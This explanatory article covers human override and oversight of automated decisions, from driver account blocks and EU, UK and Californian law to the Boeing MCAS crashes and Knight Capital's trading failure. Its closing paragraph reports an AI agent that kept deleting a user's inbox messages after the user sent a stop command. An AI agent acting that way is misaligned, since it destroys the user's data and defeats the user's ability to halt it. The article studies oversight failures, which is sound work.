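# Human override and oversight in fully automated decision systems

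## How automated decisions are made and where people stand

A fully automated decision system needs no human contribution on its normal path from input to effect. When a set condition, called the trigger, is met, the system acts without waiting for a person. This triggered action might be blocking an account, placing a trade, braking a car or deleting a file. Some of these systems apply one written rule, such as deleting every file older than ninety days. Others use machine learning, in which software works out a scoring method from past cases.

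A person may still override such a system, which means replacing, blocking or stopping what it would otherwise do. An organisation may also give someone the ongoing job of watching the system and stepping in when necessary, usually called human oversight. How much either can achieve depends a good deal on where the person stands in relation to the decision.

### From trigger to effect

A ride-hailing app might use software to turn a driver's trip records into a fraud score between 0 and 1, where a higher number means stronger suspicion. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a note on a ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, concerns a real example, in which drivers asked the company Ola for information about its "fraud probability score".

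One evening the driver takes a longer route and the score passes 0.9, which is the trigger. A decision rule ties the trigger to an action. On this imaginary platform, any score above 0.9 leads to a temporary block. In the execution step, the software changes the status of the account and the app stops offering trips. The last step is the effect on the driver, who is now earning nothing.

The threshold is invented, but the rest resembles a real case. Uber suspended some drivers after its systems flagged them for taking needless detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete, as Sterling reported in the Reuters story *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). Uber said that such suspensions were usually brief and that it would appeal the fine. Drivers cannot take rides or earn from them while suspended, as the French data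 protection authority noted in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

A person could intervene at each of the four steps. Before any trip takes place, someone picks the threshold. At the trigger, an analyst could open a map and find that the direct road was closed. At the decision rule, the platform could require the analyst to confirm the block. Just before execution, a supervisor with a list of pending blocks could cancel one, and an engineer could switch off the whole blocking function. Once the driver has lost access, the only option left is reversal, which means undoing an automated action after it has taken effect. Reversal restores the account but not the fares the driver missed on Friday night.

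Parties can dispute where a person stood in such a chain. In another case of the same date, Uber told the Amsterdam court that software with dozens of fraud rules took the initial step and two members of its risk team took the final one. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that this account did not persuade the court for three of the four drivers.

### Approval and correction

The usual terms for these positions are confusing. Computer scientists use "human in the loop" for both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose setting aside the loop metaphor and examining cause and effect instead.

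Baum and Laux define a person as being in the loop of a decision process, with an approval role, if and only if no run of the process can effectively produce an output without that person's contribution. A person on the loop has a corrective role. In this case, every default run, meaning one in which nobody outside the process steps in, produces an output, but in at least one possible run the person prevents, changes or overrides that output or the process itself. Baum and Laux liken the approver to a gate and the corrector to a switch. They define "output" broadly to include scores and recommendations as well as actions.

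An older way to describe these arrangements is the ten-level scale of automation from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between these two levels, although the scale presents the change as one more increment of machine authority. A small table supports their argument.

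| What the person does | Execute if approved (level 5) | Execute unless vetoed (level 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | The system acts | The system acts |
| Refuses | The system does not act | The system does not act |
| Nothing | The system does not act | The system acts |

The bottom row matters most because it determines what happens to cases nobody reviews. Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers in a day, and staff have time to review 200, of whom they clear 30 as innocent. With the same software, staff and quality of judgement, the platform blocks 170 drivers under level 5 and 970 under level 6, because level 5 lets the 800 unreviewed drivers carry on driving and level 6 blocks them. If the software is wrong about the unreviewed drivers at the same rate, level 6 blocks 120 of them who did nothing wrong, while level 5 lets 680 cheats keep their accounts.

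An approver is causally necessary for every output, but a corrector is necessary only for the outputs they change. Baum and Laux note that a corrector who steps in becomes causally necessary for that outcome, just as an approver is, which explains why the two jobs can feel alike to the people doing them. With unlimited time and attentive staff, the two arrangements would give the same result in every case. The difference is still not just one of degree, because people go home, fall behind or lose their connection, and an output they haven't reviewed can then take effect only if it didn't need their approval.

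Requiring approval suits actions that are worse to take wrongly than to delay, but it is not the better arrangement in general. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation* explains that the to-do list application pauses an automation before a bulk deletion and waits for the user's answer. The software company Temporal documents an AI agent (a program in which a language model proposes actions and software carries them out) that holds risky actions for approval and cancels them if the time limit runs out. If the action instead went ahead when time ran out, the reviewer would have a veto, so the presence of a timer doesn't show which of the two arrangements a system uses.

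The definitions also have a gap, because Temporal's agent as a whole fits neither of them unless a cancellation counts as an output. Actions classed as not risky go through at once, so a person is not necessary for every output. Risky actions stop without a person, so not every default run produces an output. The remedy is to divide the process and identify the person's role in each decision, as Baum and Laux do with a self-driving car that needs confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver has an approval role for lane changes and a corrective role for routing.

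If an action cannot take effect without a person's sign-off, that person's role is approval, however routine the sign-off. If the action would go ahead anyway, a person who watches and chooses not to intervene has no causal effect on that output. Their oversight may still be very valuable, because they would have vetoed a bad output.

### When correction can happen

Baum and Laux divide the corrective role by timing. They call correction synchronous, or during operation, when it can come before the output takes effect, however long the delay. For example, a supervisor can strike a pending block off the list. A platform that held its blocks overnight and released them after a morning review would still offer synchronous correction.

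Later review, or asynchronous correction, changes the decision process. Staff read a month of logs, discover that the rule mistakes road closures for fare padding, and change it. This helps future drivers, but not those the software has already blocked, unless someone also reinstates them. Reinstatement does not fit neatly into any of the three timings, because it comes too late to prevent the output and leaves the rule unchanged. That is a reason to treat reversal as a separate concept, since it is presumably what a blocked driver wants most.

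The remaining option is to set limits in advance, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory correction. The platform might cap automatic blocks at 24 hours, or forbid the software to block anyone with a passenger in the car. Because every design choice constrains what a system does later, Baum and Laux set three conditions, all required, to separate anticipatory correction from ordinary design. The limits must target a live decision process, they must be made for a particular setting of use, and people must be able to revise them in light of how the system behaves.

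Baum and Laux use automatic emergency braking as their case of an action too fast to correct during operation. The case is slightly awkward because the driver can override the system. Under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulation for cars and light vans, the system detects a likely collision, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. The driver can take control at any time by a conscious act such as steering or pressing the accelerator right down. The second definition requires only that the person change the outcome in some possible run, so the driver qualifies under its wording. Baum and Laux nonetheless hold that the driver is not meaningfully a real-time corrector.

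Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. At 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second, a stationary car 14 metres ahead is one second away. For lorries and buses, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) defines the emergency braking phase as starting when the system demands a deceleration of at least 4 metres per second squared. If the system brakes at that rate because it has mistaken a metal sign for a vehicle, a driver who needs one second to realise this and press the accelerator will already have lost 4 metres per second, or about 14 km/h, and more under harder braking. The override works, but by then most of the effects it could have prevented have already happened, including surprising whoever is following behind.

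An approval role would be worse still, since a driver who froze would get no braking at all. A person can usefully adjust the sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand instead, perhaps within a range set by law. Correction by limits set in advance may be most of the control that anyone has over very fast systems.

### The human overseer

A person can hold a corrective role but be ineffective in it. The supervisor with the list of pending blocks, for example, may have had no training, or may see only names and scores. Baum and Laux's third definition addresses this by defining a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI system. They concede that "substantially" is hard to define precisely, because there is no ground truth for what is safe enough.

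They therefore argue that an overseer's role as such is always to correct decisions, never to approve them. A trained supervisor with time, information and a working veto may protect drivers better, even while handling only a few cases, than a clerk who must click "approve" four hundred times a day and reads none of the files. The clerk blocks nothing, even though requiring a signature on every decision looks stricter.

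Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a broader definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, drawing on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They too require people to monitor and to intervene, and they add that intervening takes both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the control to carry it out. They measure effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so a well-prepared overseer who prevents nothing is not effective. They also expect several people to share the work, in at least three layers. On the driver platform, the supervisor who deals with single blocks would be in the real-time layer. An analyst who notices that blocks cluster around one closed bridge, and has the rule rewritten, would be in the systemic layer. An officer who enforces the platform's legal and contractual duties would be in the compliance layer.

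The same person sometimes has to both approve and oversee. In Baum and Laux's example, the occupant of a self-driving car must enter the destination, which the car cannot choose alone, and be ready to take over the driving. The two roles remain distinct, but they conflict. Someone whose task is to keep a process moving is badly placed to criticise it and is susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Baum and Laux suggest placing an independent overseer at a higher layer, or having the software show operators where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark, but they do not claim that either removes the conflict.

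The overseer's judgement may also not be independent of the system. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its models have changed the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still overrule an alert, but judges it using an understanding of risk that came partly from the same system.

### Reliability, safety and correctness

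A manager at the platform who says the blocking software works could mean that it is reliable, safe or correct. Reliability is the probability that a system performs as specified for a given time under given conditions, such as the probability that the software blocks every account whose score passes 0.9, and no others, through a month of ordinary traffic. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm in the whole setting where the system operates. The software is unsafe if a block can leave a passenger stranded beside a motorway at night. Correctness is the agreement of a decision with the facts and with the law or purpose it should serve. A block is incorrect if the driver was only following a diversion.

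## When human involvement counts as a decision

European data protection law restricts important decisions that software takes alone, so a company has reason to show that a person took them. The usual evidence is a signature or a click on "approve". The argument that a person signed, and so a person decided, needs four premises:

1. A person signed off this particular outcome.
2. The outcome could not have taken effect without the signature.
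3. A person whose signature is necessary has, in the eyes of the law, taken part in deciding.
4. The outcome that the person signed is the decision the law regulates.

Whether someone signed, and whether the block waited for the signature, are questions of fact that a company can settle with its logs if it kept them. If a member of staff signs on Monday for a block that began on Friday, the signature was not necessary, and the argument that the block depended on human approval fails. If the logs show that the block waited for the signature, the person had an approval role. The remaining dispute is about law, because a necessary signature may still not be enough, and it may be attached to the wrong thing.

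### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, as in a fraud score. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

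Human review takes a decision out of Article 22 only if it is meaningful and more than a token gesture. Europe's national regulators took this position in 2018 guidelines issued through the Article 29 Working Party, the forerunner of the European Data Protection Board. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which one keystroke by an employee would exempt a decision. A company cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

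On the imaginary driver platform, a clerk whose manager reinstates every block the clerk refuses has no authority, and a clerk who cannot read a GPS trace is not competent. The clerk also needs enough time. Someone who handles four hundred blocks in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to read a score but hardly enough to open the trip record, look for a road closure and read the driver's message. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of human control, and one that degrades into rubber-stamping as volume grows.

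The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published its own draft test for consultation in March 2025. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), the test requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when a case calls for it. It is hard to check from the outside whether they do. An override rate of zero could mean that reviewers approve everything without scrutiny or that the software was right every time, and someone would have to reread the files to find out which.

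Courts have applied a similar standard. In the case about Uber's risk team, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that, for three of the four drivers, Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, despite the signature.

### When the score is the decision

Even a careful reviewer may act only after the decision the law regulates has been made. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet future payments and sells the figure to banks and other businesses. After being refused credit, an applicant known in the court papers as OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but would not disclose how it weighted the factors. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

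The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also saw a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

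A loan officer's signature on the refusal therefore does not settle whether a human made the decision, because the regulated decision may have happened earlier, at another company. Baum and Laux concede that their causal analysis can help frame, but not answer, the question of whether a score is legally a decision.

The Court did not specify a threshold for "strongly." A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that an officer relies on the score. An officer who refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores may be copying the score, or may have read every file and correctly judged 98 applicants to be bad risks. A better test would be to change the score, leave the rest of the file alone, and see whether the decision changes. If it nearly always does, the officer is adding very little.

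It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when a single company both calculates a score and makes the decision. The gap that troubled the Court arose because one firm knew how the score was calculated and another made the decision. A platform that calculates its own fraud scores can explain them, so a court might look at its whole process and ask whether the staff's review was meaningful.

### The Uber fine

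The AP's case against Uber was simpler because, as CNIL reports the AP's reasoning, there was no human intervention in the decision-making process. The AP announced a fine of €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary of the decision, dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low.

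The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. It went to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The AP also found that Uber had not given drivers enough information about the automated decisions, in breach of Article 13 of the GDPR. According to the AP, Uber has since stopped both violations.

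Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said in the authority's statement, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." With the word "first", Verdier was describing an approval role, in which the driver keeps earning until someone has looked at the case.

Uber's reply differs for permanent and temporary deactivations. The AP says that software alone sometimes removed low-rated drivers permanently, while Uber told Reuters that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, as Sterling reported. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) identifies this as the dispute an appeal would test. If Uber can show that it had human reviewers, the argument will move on to what they did, as it did in the Amsterdam court.

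Uber's point that fraud suspensions were usually brief is relevant to whether a suspension affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, not to whether software imposed it. Uber's case on significance looks weak, since even a brief suspension stops the driver's income from the app. A very short suspension might not be significant enough, but the AP has not published the full decision, so outsiders cannot see how it dealt with duration.

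Uber also called the fine disproportionate, pointing out that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year and one ground for deactivation, and excludes all fraud suspensions. The AP has given no total of its own. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, while the legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

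The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gave member states until 2 December 2026 to adopt national rules requiring a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. A company could still have an employee simply sign off on what the software decided, so the question of what counts as a human decision will arise under these rules too.

### The British and Californian rules

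The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so the regulators' interpretation is now part of the statute. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22D lets the government make regulations specifying arrangements that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

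This stricter definition comes with a more permissive rule. Article 22B still bans, with exceptions, significant automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health records or ethnic origin. For most other decisions, a company may let software decide if it follows Article 22C, which requires it to inform people about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and give them access to human intervention. A British platform could therefore block drivers automatically for suspicious detours without needing one of the EU's three exceptions.

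In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to PPC Land. A company could then rely on software alone even if a person could have made the decision. PPC Land adds that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text.

California enacted SB 947, a law on automated decisions at work, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

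The word "primarily" makes it harder to defend a decision by pointing to a token signature. Article 22 does not apply if a company shows meaningful human involvement. In California, a company with a person in the process still has duties if it relied primarily on the software. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is unlikely to trouble a large employer unless there are many violations.

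Legislators weakened the bill before it became law. The April 2026 version required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. That version also covered the deactivation of platform workers and barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or primary input. In June, a California State Assembly committee still described the requirement as "independent corroboration." The final law allows the human reviewer to corroborate the output with the same data the system used to produce it. It also drops the ban on relying mainly on customer ratings and lists online customer reviews as acceptable supporting evidence.

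The final duties concern employees. The word "deactivation" appears only in a clause on the burden of proof, apparently left over from an earlier draft. California treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors, so drivers like those who complained about Uber would probably gain little from these duties.

### Presence and effectiveness

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to the system as a whole rather than to individual decisions. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

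The standard changed during drafting. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) lists full understanding of the system among the requirements in a draft of the Act. The adopted text requires overseers to "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and limitations, which is easier than full understanding when a system has learned its scoring method from data.

High-risk systems include those that companies use to evaluate workers or end a working relationship, so the Act could cover software that deactivates drivers. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for these systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those in employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products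 such as machinery.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22, as worded, concerns whether a person was present in the chain of decision, while Article 14 concerns whether a person was effective as an overseer. A clerk who clicks "approve" without reading could meet a requirement of presence, but a trained supervisor who handles only a few cases could not. Baum and Laux conclude that well-designed oversight under Article 14 may offer stronger protection than the human sign-off Article 22 seems to require.

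Those who enforce Article 22 do not read it that way, so the contrast is too sharp as an account of the law in practice. The 2018 guidelines already required authority, competence and attention to the relevant data. The AP's draft excludes rubber stamps, the Amsterdam court examined what lay behind the signatures, and the British statute contains the word "meaningful". Baum and Laux partly avoid this objection by referring to the article's wording, and they have a point that the wording leaves regulators and courts to decide how much human involvement is enough. Guidelines do not bind courts, and a company reading only the text could easily conclude that a signature is sufficient.

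The word "effectively" does not by itself guarantee real oversight, because an organisation can easily appoint an overseer in name only. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum et al., 2024) proposes a more general account of effective oversight than the Act contains, and notes critics' concern that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems.

The more lasting difference is what each article applies to. Suppose the driver platform blocks 1,000 accounts in a day. A well-trained overseer watches the pattern, inspects 50 cases and has a working stop button. That could be good oversight under Article 14. But the other 950 blocks took effect with no human involvement, so each is a solely automated decision under Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, similarly conclude from the SCHUFA ruling that meeting the AI Act's oversight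 rules does not rule out an automated decision under Article 22. Conversely, a platform where staff carefully read every file but nobody can switch off the software would satisfy Article 22 and fail Article 14.

Article 14, on human oversight, also contains an approval requirement, which is awkward for Baum and Laux's view that oversight as such is always corrective. When an AI system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, the organisation using it may generally take no action until at least two competent people have separately confirmed the match. Baum and Laux say that they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, so the clause does not refute their definition. But it shows that the legislators regarded approval as a form of oversight when a mistake could lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

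### A reviewer who sees only the machine's figures

Suppose an analyst at the driver platform has good training, ten minutes for each case and full authority to refuse a block. The screen shows only a fraud score of 0.94 and the label "needless detour", so the analyst has no basis for disagreeing. This review fails under the 2018 guidelines because the analyst has not considered all the relevant data, and a British court would have trouble calling it meaningful. It should also fail in California, at least where the person affected is an employee, because the reviewer there has to corroborate the system's output with other information and this analyst has none.

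The platform then adds the trip record, which shows that the driver covered 14 kilometres when the shortest route was 9. The software used this record to calculate the score, so under SB 947 the analyst may rely on it. By checking it, the analyst might notice that the trip belonged to another driver or that the passenger had added a stop. But if the bridge on the short route was closed and the record does not include closures, the analyst will see an unexplained detour and confirm the block in good faith. The law bars the employer from using output that the reviewer finds incomplete, but here the analyst has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The independent investigation in the April version would have been more likely to find the closure.

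The guidelines' condition is better, though "all the relevant data" is a demanding standard for a reviewer who does not yet know what the explanation might be. A more practical test is whether the reviewer can get information that could show the machine is wrong, including information the machine never had. On the driver platform, the easiest way to get it is to ask the driver before confirming the block. A reviewer who can do that and has time to is making a decision, even if they usually agree with the score.

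### Review only on appeal

Another platform blocks accounts automatically and promises that a trained person will review any block a driver contests. Even if those reviews are excellent, the original block took effect without human involvement, so it was a solely automated decision under Article 22. The appeal can serve as one of the required safeguards, but only if the block already falls under an exception, such as being necessary for the contract. Uber's statement that drivers can dispute suspensions therefore only partly answers the AP.

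The same arrangement would often be lawful in the UK, provided the platform also informed drivers and heard their side. It would come too late for a dismissal in California, because when announcing the decision, the employer must send the employee a notice stating that a human has reviewed the decision and corroborated the output.

An appeal also helps only those who make one. If 15% of 1,000 blocked drivers did nothing wrong, as on the imaginary platform earlier, 150 drivers were wrongly blocked. An AP survey that PPC Land cites found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know of their right to human intervention in automated decisions. If the same proportion of innocent drivers did not know and never appealed, about 60 would stay blocked, even if all the others appealed and the reviewer made no mistakes. Drivers may know their rights better than the general public does. A clear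 notice would also help, which is a good reason for the British duty to inform.

It is sometimes right for software to act before a person reviews the case. If it detects that a stranger has taken over a driver's account at midnight, leaving the account open until an analyst arrives in the morning could put passengers in danger. A quick automatic block followed by a prompt review is then better than waiting for approval, and a legislature can reasonably allow it. The company should still describe the block as an automated decision with a right of appeal, because the driver needs to know that nobody has looked at the case yet.

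## What an override needs in order to work

When the driver platform wrongly decides to block a driver, staff can cancel the block, replace it with a milder measure, switch off the blocking software, or restore the account if the driver is already locked out. People call all four actions overrides, but each needs different controls and leaves different problems behind.

| Act | On the driver platform | What it leaves behind |
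|---|---|---|
| Blocking one action | Cancel the pending block | The software moves on to the next driver |
| Replacing the action | Ask the driver for an explanation instead | The same faulty rule, plus a substitute that could also be wrong |
| Stopping the system | Switch off automatic blocking | Drivers who are already locked out, and real fraud that nobody is catching |
| Reversing the action | Reinstate the account | The lost fares, and the rule that caused the block |

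Reversal repairs what the system did, so it is not strictly an override. The table includes it because a person in a hurry will use whichever control is nearest, and using a control meant for one of these acts can make another harder.

### Five conditions and a deadline

For an override to work, the person has to:

1. detect that something is wrong;
2. understand it well enough to pick an act that helps;
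3. have the authority to carry out that act;
4. have a means of doing so that works on the day;
5. act in time.

Detection requires some visible trace of the fault, and even then people can miss it when their attention drifts. How much the person needs to understand depends on the act. To replace a block with something better, the supervisor has to know what the driver did, whereas to switch off the software it is enough to know that the blocks are going wrong. Authority has to cover mistaken stops as well as justified ones, or staff will wait until they are certain. (A checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, calls this "stop-the-line" authority.)

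An override fails if any one of the five conditions is not met. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The odds may well be worse in a real emergency, because the fault that makes an override necessary can also hide the evidence, slow the display or disable the control.

An inequality expresses the time condition:

*detection time + decision time + execution time < time until the action becomes irreversible*

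Both sides are measured from when the fault first leaves a trace that someone could notice. Execution time lasts until the effect stops, which may be well after someone presses the button.

Suppose the platform holds each block for ten minutes before it takes effect. The supervisor checks the list every fifteen minutes and needs two minutes to judge a case and one minute to cancel it, so the supervisor must see a block within seven minutes after it appears. If blocks appear at random times and one at a time, the supervisor sees seven out of fifteen, or 47%, soon enough. Even with training, authority and a working button, the supervisor is too late to cancel more than half of the wrong blocks. If the platform held blocks for twenty minutes, the same supervisor would reach all of them in time.

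Some harms build up over time, with no single deadline. A locked-out driver loses a little more every hour, and a faulty trading program loses money with every order. The total harm is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the sum of the three times, so a late override is still worth making, although it prevents less harm the later it comes.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service with flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). During manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down if a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. A reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors was enough to trigger it. False readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March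 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The pilots could override MCAS in two ways. Electric trim switches on the control wheels moved the stabiliser back, reversing what MCAS had just done. Two cutout switches between the seats disconnected the stabiliser's motor from electric commands, which stopped MCAS altogether. Boeing counted on pilots to use these switches.

But Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. In a 2020 report, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called this concealment. They also found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, and that Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning this.

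Boeing's safety case depended on how pilots would react. According to the US accident investigator's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it with the ordinary controls, trim away the extra force at once, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing therefore classed an unwanted activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so it did not have to carry out the more rigorous failure analysis that the two higher classes require.

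Boeing tested the assumptions about pilot response in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser directly. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this movement in practice, so the test left out the other alarms the reading would set off. The congressional staff found that one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.

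On the Lion Air flight, the false reading also started the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. Speed and altitude readings on the captain's side differed from those on the first officer's side. After the crew retracted the flaps, the nose went down for ten seconds. The captain pulled back on the column in under two seconds, faster than the response time assumed in the guidelines. But he was reacting to a heavy control column, and neither pilot worked out that the stabiliser was running away. In the last six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the crew trimmed against it each time but never stopped the system. Near the end, the first officer was pulling with a force of 103 pounds. The certification limit is 75 pounds with both hands, and then only briefly.

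The evening before, a different crew faced the same fault on the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and landed safely. People who blamed the next crew can point to this flight, which proves that the cutout worked and that pilots could find it. However, an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat had recognised the problem and told the crew what to do, and flight data showed that they took three minutes and forty seconds to understand it. The safety assessment had assumed a much faster override that did not need a third pilot. The captain then left the use of the switches out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn of it.

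The Ethiopian crew were better placed to understand the fault, because Boeing had by then sent operators a bulletin about the runaway stabiliser procedure. After the second activation they discussed the cutout switches and used them. But the stabiliser was by then tilted nose-down, and the switches also disabled the electric trim, the quick way of moving it back. The crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact the recorder shows two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated and pushed the nose down again. The NTSB drew this sequence from preliminary accident reports. If it is right, the crew stopped the system and then had to restart it to reverse its effect.

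### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital failed to stop a faulty program for 45 minutes, even though they had telephones, screens and colleagues to ask. The firm, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million. The account below follows the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which the SEC, the US markets regulator, issued with Knight's consent. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

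The program, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a software flag that had once activated Power Peg, so orders carrying the flag ran the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg had originally used a counter to stop once a customer's order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function, so the eighth server kept sending orders after that point.

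The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold by mistake.

Knight had evidence of the problem before the first bad trade. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

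When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, so staff had to remember them. The screen also raised no automatic alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy, as it was that morning because of the fault. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these were coming from.

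The technicians had no procedure telling them when to disconnect the router. They looked for the cause while it continued to trade, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse because Power Peg then handled the flagged orders on those servers too, although removing a recent change is a sensible response when something breaks just after an update. To replace the faulty behaviour with an earlier version they trusted, the technicians had to understand the fault, whereas they could have disconnected the router with much less understanding of it.

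A firm has to decide in advance who may disconnect a router and at what point, because the engineer on duty cannot work out the likely loss in time. At 9:35, nobody knew that losses would average about $10 million for each minute the fault ran, so the choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. Customers depend on a router that carries about 1% of US share trading, and an engineer who disconnects it over a false alarm will have to justify the decision. The SEC also concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

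Knight could also have had the software stop itself. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, but no similar control linked the account holding the unwanted positions to the router. If those positions grew at an even pace, they passed the account's $2 million limit within the first second. That limit might have been too low for the whole firm, but at the same pace even a $100 million limit would have stopped the trading in about forty seconds.

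Reversing the trades was expensive. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held shares it had bought, and it lost $460 million on them. Other investors who traded during the 45 minutes got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

### Agents that delete things

Both Boeing and Knight had some means of override that would have worked if someone had used it early enough. With AI agents, the override itself has failed. In February 2026 an agent was deleting messages from its user's inbox. The user had detected the fault, understood it and had the authority to intervene, but the stop message sent from a phone had no effect.

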